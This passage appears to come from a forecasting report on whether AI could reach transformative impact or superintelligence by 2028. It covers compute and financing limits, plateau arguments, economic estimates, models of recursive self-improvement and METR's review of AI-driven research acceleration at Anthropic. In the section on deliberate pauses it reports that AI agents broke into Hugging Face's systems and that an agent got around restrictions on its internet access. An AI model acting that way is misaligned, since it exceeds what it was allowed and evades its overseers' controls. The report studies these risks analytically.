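| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
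| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in the scale of a computing cluster adds roughly a year to its lead time. Investors want to see what one cluster earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay every later step, and a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would put in 2030 arrives around 2035. Exceptions are possible, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years.

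Developers have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer runs account for about a third of the 4.8x yearly growth since 2020, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to just under 3x a year unless developers added hardware faster.

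Electricity looks like a weaker constraint before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and says that efforts already under way could feasibly support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also says that chip supply is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment continues.

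Financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the AI build-out, even though the sums have become very large. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom or Google, which profit when Anthropic deploys more of the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion for chips without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. But lenders are counting on revenue growth, so if models stopped improving for some other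 reason, the money for more compute could shrink soon afterwards.

### Data, hard-to-check work and learning on the job

Developers first train language models on enormous amounts of text, and the supply is finite. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same material. That would be enough for training runs of 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² arithmetic operations. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the largest run possible at Abilene at about 4×10²⁷. If training runs grow 3.55x a year, they would reach the lower limit around 2028 and the upper one not until the mid-2030s.

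The supply of useful training text may be smaller than the word count suggests. A reader's comment on *Slowdown After 2028* gives the example of 10,000 descriptions of different churches, which look like varied data but all teach a model the same thing about a building's purpose. AI-generated text could extend the supply.

A data shortage matters less if models can learn from practice. Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works well when a program can check the answer, such as a calculation or code that has to pass a test. No program can check whether a company chose the right merger or an editor cut the right paragraph. Feedback on such decisions comes late, takes experts' time, and often depends on which expert gives it. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to these decisions,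 benchmark scores could keep rising while AI's usefulness for much office work levels off.

This kind of plateau could happen without any future shortage and may already have begun. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, even though two of them led its general index of AI capabilities. The test covers one employer at one time, so it is evidence of a gap but not of a stall, which would mean that successive models had stopped getting closer to the standard.

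Learning on the job is a separate difficulty, and it led Dwarkesh Patel to keep hiring people for his podcast. A deployed model normally learns nothing permanent from its work, so it can use a lesson later only if somebody, or the model itself, writes it down for the model to read again. Reading a long record also takes time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that for two GPT-5.6 models, the delay before an answer begins grows with the square of the length of the text, so a record ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long to process. For two Claude 5 models the growth is close to proportional, which suggests that better design can remove much of this delay. The harder problem is that reading notes may never replace six months of experience. If it can't, AI may stay unsuitable for many jobs until somebody finds another method, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

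### The plateau case against the record

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have started. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. They also tried a version that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models, which passes its steepest point in November 2024, and one for reasoning, which does so in June 2026. In this version, growth looks exponential only because a new breakthrough takes over as the last one fades, so the exponential growth ends without another breakthrough.

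The single curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes, which gives the newest models almost all the weight, and they chose their curve to minimise that error. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where early models count as much as late ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a firm forecast.

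Newer data fit neither version. An S-curve is steepest at half its final height, so a steepest point in June 2025 means the horizon can never exceed twice that month's level. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised tests, which puts the ceiling at roughly seven hours. In March 2026, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The two-curve version stayed close to METR's old seven-month trend until July 2026, and that trend also gives only about seven hours for March. However, METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't show whether growth has slowed since then.

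Other tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though the test was corrected between those dates. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. There was clearly no general plateau in 2025 or 2026. But computers can check FrontierMath answers, so the rise in scores doesn't rule out a plateau in work that they can't check.

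Growth in computing power hasn't visibly slowed at the frontier either. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New capacity worldwide grew about 2.5x a year over roughly the same period, down from 6x in 2023. Epoch AI found no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown.

The most convincing reason to expect a slowdown is that the leading AI companies have been adding computing power faster than the chip industry can expand the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total only tripled. This was possible because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while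 the world's total triples, they will have about 40% of it after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow little faster than the world's total.

To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is already almost 1% of world output, and three doublings would bring it to nearly 8%. Only an economy that AI had already begun to transform could afford this. Epoch AI expects slower growth rather than a sudden stop, because companies could still buy better chips and find better algorithms. If the projection starts from the article's date of May 2026, the two companies would reach 40% in late 2028, so most of the slowdown would come after the two-year window. It could come sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also claim much larger shares.

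### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow progress. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

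A pause could look like a plateau on a chart of capabilities, but it has different consequences. In a technical plateau, more research effort brings little improvement. A company that pauses still has its methods and can resume, and its computing power may keep growing meanwhile. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, when these pauses took place, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so OpenAI's pauses hadn't delayed newer models for long.

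A pause of a few weeks should therefore delay the capability date by a few weeks at most. Holding back the whole field for a year would require all the main competitors to stop, most likely under an agreement between governments. A forecaster should estimate the probability of that separately from the probability of a technical plateau. A company that delays only a system's release lengthens the adoption lag but doesn't delay the capability date.

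### The impact of systems that already exist

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, its effects would still grow for years. Firms would keep learning what existing models are good for, and they would find it easier to organise work around a product that no longer changed every few months. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted by the think tank AEI, wrote in 2025 that even that year's models would bring a decade of major changes to medicine, law, education and coding. The supply of AI labour would grow too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6x in a year, and a company that stopped training larger models could use its chips to run more copies of existing ones.

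The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of these effects in 2024. Cunningham (2025) sets out his calculation in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. About 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives about 1.2%, but wages are only part of what a task costs, so total factor productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

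Every number in this calculation describes AI as it was in the early 2020s. The calculation doesn't allow for new models that can do tasks earlier ones couldn't, so it is in effect a forecast of a plateau. The same is largely true of several other forecasts that Cunningham collects, including those from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Goldman Sachs. The last column of the table doubles each yearly figure.

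| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Added growth per year | Added in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | automates 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 points | 0.14% |
| Penn Wharton | automates 23% of exposed tasks; savings rise from 25% to 40% | 0.15 points | 0.3% |
| IMF, for Europe | Acemoglu's method over five years | 0.2 points | 0.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | handles tasks up to level 4 of 7 in difficulty | 1.5 points | 3% |

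Even these two-year totals are probably too high for the period to December 2028, because Penn Wharton expects the largest yearly gain in 2032, and Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts only once adoption is widespread. Forecasts that assume AI will go on to automate nearly everything are much higher. Korinek and Suh, also in Cunningham's list, get growth of about 18% a year if full automation takes twenty years.

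Some economists expect AI to keep improving but still predict small economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. On average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Many of them evidently expect a long adoption lag.

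Even a much more generous estimate of AI's impact during a plateau falls far short of transformative. Suppose that by December 2028 people used AI for a fifth of all working hours, several times the share in 2024, and got 25% more done in those hours. Output would be 5% higher, adding about 2.5 points to growth in each of the two years. That would be an extraordinary boost for a rich country, but added to ordinary world growth of 3%, it would bring growth to 5.5% a year, well below the 15% threshold for transformative impact.

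AI doing half of today's knowledge work is slightly less unlikely, because it depends on how good the systems are when progress stops. If the best systems of late 2026 can't yet work to an employer's standard, two years of wider use won't get them to half. If they are already as capable as the most optimistic researchers believe, they could in principle do that much, but firms would have to adopt them many times faster than they adopted electric motors or the PC.

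## How AI research by AI could produce a fast takeoff

Progress could speed up if AI took over the research that improves it. Researchers at an AI company decide which experiments to run, write the code, run it on the company's chips and interpret the results. AI systems already write much of the code. If they could do the rest as well, each new system would help to build a better one, and the result might be a fast takeoff, with superintelligence following within about a year.

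In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that an explosion wouldn't necessarily follow. Even if AI does all the research, the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. The research may also run short of something that AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

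### The feedback condition

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for better algorithms can describe this race between stronger researchers and harder problems. With research effort of every kind in place of experiment compute alone, it becomes

*growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)*

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and R is research effort. As before, λ sets how much extra effort helps (it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work), and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

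While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI is doing all the research.

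In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain r as the number of times software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. They use the human population as an example of r above 1. It took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people meant more ideas about how to produce food.

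The evidence for software is mixed. Epoch AI's estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources) and about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. These estimates are based on how much less compute a program needs for the same task. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted such estimates upwards because better software can also do new things, and downwards because experiments need compute. Their resulting estimate of r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

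Outcomes differ greatly across that range. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8x | over 4,000 years |
| 1 | 1x | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89x | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61x | 8 months |

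If r is 0.4, software would in practice stop improving by itself, and only more chips could keep progress going. Even at the central estimate of 1.2, progress accelerates fairly mildly. Ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times better, would take eleven months less than they would at a steady rate.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The chance rises to about 90% when they include two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more of them. But a new leading-edge chip factory currently takes four to five years to build, so these loops would contribute little to a takeoff before December 2028. The percentages leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress.

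Any acceleration has to end. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that if a quantity's growth rate kept rising as the quantity grew, the quantity would become infinite on a finite date. Real systems meet limits well before that, and the curve flattens into an S. Nobody knows where those limits are for AI research. They could be far beyond human level, or just above it, in which case the takeoff would end without superintelligence.

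### Why a shortage of experiments weakens the loop

An AI company can run many copies of an AI researcher, but each copy also needs chips to test its ideas. If the chips for experiments are already in full use, extra copies mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that labour accounts for a quarter of research effort and experiment compute for the rest:

*R = labour^¼ × compute^¾*

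A hundredfold increase in labour with no extra compute then multiplies research effort by only 3.2. The feedback condition also becomes much harder to meet, because only labour grows with A. The effective value of λ falls to a quarter of what it was, so growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 4. Whitfill and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which only compute limits the search for better algorithms. Labour's share is then zero, and software alone can't produce a takeoff.

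Compute would still grow during a takeoff. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5x a year and spending on compute about 2.5x. Together these would give an AI company nearly four times as much computing power after a year, but AI labour could grow by a much larger factor in the same time.

AIs doing research could also get more out of the chips they have, by pursuing ideas that need fewer experiments or by choosing experiments better. Excellent human researchers learn more from each experiment than average ones do, even if they don't run more of them. If AI became much better at this than any person, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress less. This is why research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is so important in forecasts of a fast takeoff.

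### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues compare the feedback condition with recent data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human staff or compute. Their condition is that the effect of existing software on further improvement plus the effect of more capable AI exceeds 1. In the equation above, these effects are 1−β and λ, so the condition holds exactly when λ exceeds β.

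They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents came out, each point has raised it by about 9%. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in research productivity each year, while 15% would compound to an eightfold rise.

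The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Developers in METR's original trial badly misjudged this, so the true figure may be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could become strong enough without a sudden breakthrough. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure about the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress. A shortage of data or compute could halt an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for either bottleneck overwhelming.

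The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the loop has crossed the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition and shows that more staff or more chips can speed up research without strengthening the feedback. Conversely, a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks at first like ordinary growth. If companies learn from each other's published methods and tools, the field as a whole can also cross the threshold before any single company does. Steep benchmark curves are therefore weaker evidence than measurements of how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, but AI companies have published few such measurements.

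### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

| Stage | Ends with | What drives it | What the group has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated Coder | growth in compute, human staff and AI assistance | how capable AI must be to replace the coders |
| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher | faster coding; AI's taste at the start and how fast it improves | how much better the best researchers are, and how soon AI matches them |
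| Self-improvement | superintelligence | better taste and more compute, against harder problems | whether each doubling comes faster, and how research skill carries over to other work |

The model's inputs are projections of an AI company's compute and human workforce, and estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. The model combines training compute and software quality into "effective compute", the amount of training compute that would give the same capability without the better software. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters to get a probability distribution for the date of each milestone.

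An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the model, it uses 5% of the company's compute and by itself matches what all the human coders could do without AI. In December 2025 the group used METR's time horizon to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, which required guessing how long a task it must be able to complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years.

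Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but somebody still has to decide which to run. The next stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste in experiments matches the best human researcher's and which makes human researchers unnecessary. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, estimated that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. He based his forecast of how quickly AI would improve from the median level to the top on how quickly it had passed through the human range on other measures.

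After that, AI improves itself. The model defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. To see whether research taste alone could drive the process, the group looks at how long each doubling of research speed takes if nothing else improves. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 under the formula behind the table above, so taste alone would not produce an accelerating loop. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

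Fewer simulations, 26%, go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. At least 12% therefore have an accelerating loop that is too slow to reach superintelligence within a year. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available.

The group says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo trusts the model less for the length of the takeoff than for the date of the Automated Coder. This is reasonable, since people can already measure coding assistants, but nobody has observed an AI company that runs without human researchers.

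### METR's simpler model

Even the date of the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. Thomas Kwa points this out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026.

A small change in such a setting compounds over many doublings. Suppose an Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the next doubling takes four months. If the rest take equally long, the wait is 40 months. If each is 10% shorter than the last, the wait falls to 26 months, and if each is 10% longer, it rises to 64. The record so far is too short to show which is right. The group expects shorter doublings because AI should eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point.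 This reasoning is sensible, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon at all. AI automates a share *f* of research tasks, and people do the rest. Because people are slower, they set the pace, and research labour speeds up by a factor of

*1 / (1 − f)*

Automating half the tasks makes it 2x, 95% makes it 20x and 99% makes it 100x. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

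Kwa estimates that in January 2026 AI could automate between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks. In the middle of his range for the speed of automation, raising the share from 50% to 99% requires about 500,000 times more effective compute. He assumes that software currently improves 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate, the change would take about five years. His full model also includes the speedup from automating research and the slowdown from harder problems, and its median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

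Kwa's parameter ranges also suggest that the loop would be weak without new chips. At the middle of his ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.21 and β is 0.65, a ratio of about a third. With that ratio, progress would fade if AI labour grew in proportion to software quality while compute stayed fixed. This hardly affects the date in his simulations, because compute grows every year and drives much of the progress.

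The model can't be used to estimate how fast superintelligence would follow, because it leaves out superhuman research taste and rules out accelerating growth unless the inputs accelerate. Kwa chose several of these assumptions to be conservative. Even so, research output in most simulations reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, and he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This is a strong case for dramatic change in the 2030s, but it offers little support for a takeoff by 2028, which would require something the model leaves out.

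### Extrapolating coding uplift

Kwa suggested that direct measures of AI's usefulness, such as uplift, would give more precise forecasts than the time horizon. Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift their preferred measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An uplift of 2x means engineers write software twice as fast with AI. Since 1x means no benefit, Lifland et al. extrapolate the part above 1, which they assume grows exponentially.

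Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The quantity (uplift − 1) therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

*log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings*

*4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months*

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time moves the date as follows.

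| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 32x needed | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Under Kokotajlo's median estimates, the Automated Coder arrives about seven months before the two-year window closes in December 2028, so superintelligence would have to follow within about seven months to fall inside the window. A slower transition would fit only if the Automated Coder arrived earlier, for example because uplift is higher today, or growing faster, than those estimates.

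The evidence for each number is thin. The 4x uplift comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.2x is the upper estimate from METR's unreliable attempt to update its trial. Kokotajlo also considered the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour. The 32x is the median threshold in the full AI Futures Model, which doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people.

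The 3.5-month doubling time relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues use a longer doubling time because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They argue that staff exaggeration wouldn't change the growth rate much unless it was getting worse. However, the earlier figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. Part of the apparent growth could come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged. Kokotajlo allows for some of this with his five-month estimate, since he partly defers to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

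A reader of the forecast raised the more basic objection that no speedup of human coders, however large, shows that AI could work without them. Under Kwa's formula, a 20x speedup could still leave people doing 5% of the original work. If AI can't do that 5%, a company that dismissed its engineers would produce nothing. Lifland and colleagues expect AI eventually to do every coding task, so their full model allows automation to reach 100%. Whether it gets there soon after 20x depends on how hard the last few tasks are, which is hard to infer from today's uplift figures.

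In the full model, uplift grows faster than a steady exponential as coding approaches full automation. Lifland and colleagues also forecast from the time horizon and from AI companies' revenue, then adjust the result by judgement. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters.

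### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

Lifland's December 2025 estimates cover the whole progression from Automated Coder to superintelligence. He started from the model's results and adjusted them for factors the model leaves out.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | After Lifland's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

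A fast takeoff starts after the Automated Coder, when AI can automate research as a whole. If AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, that period therefore includes a fast takeoff, so the chance of a fast takeoff should be somewhat higher than 30% once an Automated Coder exists.

Most of Lifland's adjustment falls between one and three years, where he raises the probability from 17% to 30%. His main reason is that AI could also automate chip design and manufacture, and eventually much of the economy, none of which the model covers. These would take longer than software to have an effect. He also thinks AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs less compute. The extra probability matters little for a forecast that ends in December 2028. If an Automated Coder arrived in May 2028 and superintelligence took another two years, superintelligence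 would arrive well over a year after the forecast ends.

The August 2026 update made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower by simulating the time a company needs to train a new AI with an improved algorithm, which earlier versions left out. This reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs, so Lifland's 26%, which predates the change, is probably a little too high. The AI Futures Project concedes that there might be similar delays it hasn't thought of. Halstead allows for them by assuming, in about a quarter of his simulations, that the step from Automated Coder to AI as good as top human experts at virtually everything takes at least six months.

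Burtsev shows that such delays matter because, however fast the research goes, a gain can't improve later research until the company has built and tested the next system. Suppose each gain in one generation leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next. Over two years, the gain can grow at most about fivefold with six-month development cycles, or about 26-fold with three-month cycles. A takeoff that lasts only a few months would therefore need very short development cycles, a very strong feedback loop, or improvements that work without training a new model.

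Other recent evidence points towards a faster takeoff. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves because of a forthcoming evaluation by the same organisation. If AI already has good taste when coding becomes fully automated, the second stage could be short. However, the Opus 5 result covers only tasks with checkable answers, and a research programme that takes a year to produce results is much harder to judge.

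An early Automated Coder may also make a fast takeoff more likely. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all simulations have a taste loop stronger than the median assumption in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. The share is 35% among simulations in which a coding AI slightly more advanced than the Automated Coder arrives in 2027. The difference is partly due to the group's assumption that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that this link is real. A later takeoff could also be very fast, since AI companies would have far more compute by then.

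The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or pauses like OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2026. A forecast of what will actually happen has to use lower probabilities, especially for a fast takeoff, which a pause of a few months could delay past the deadline.

Even if AI research takes off and a company no longer needs any human researchers, the result might not be superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work needs. A company can quickly test a faster training method, but much economic work is hard to check, and AI could stall on it. The AI Futures Model converts skill at AI research into general ability, but the group describes the conversion as very rough.

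## How likely superintelligence is within eighteen months

Until the autumn of 2026, the main evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research came from companies' surveys of their own staff. METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. In a report published on 5 November, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Within a week, several forecasters had moved their dates for a fully automated AI researcher into 2027. Experts and superforecasters polled in the spring had put AGI around the middle of the century. None of them gave a probability for superintelligence by June 2028, so a two-year forecast has to extrapolate from their dates for automated researchers and AGI.

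### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency, records of training compute, internal surveys and counts of code changes, and they interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

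The main measurement METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result is based partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Adding the newest internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

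METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. Most of the project staff think that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3x or 3x, and they disagreed among themselves. METR would normally expect little acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on how fast compute grows.

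The 1.9x is also a ratio, so it depends partly on how fast growth was in the earlier period. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration could be the company catching up. The AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But METR might have underestimated the speedup, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

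### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had developed. A month later, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

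METR had the data to test Todd's alternative explanation, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* estimates that AI contributed perhaps 80% of the speedup in October 2026, but describes the figure as uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

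AI has so far contributed mostly by helping people. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It holds this view tentatively, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

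Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the speedup. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

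Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

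METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its research was speeding up. However, METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report of August for understating the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

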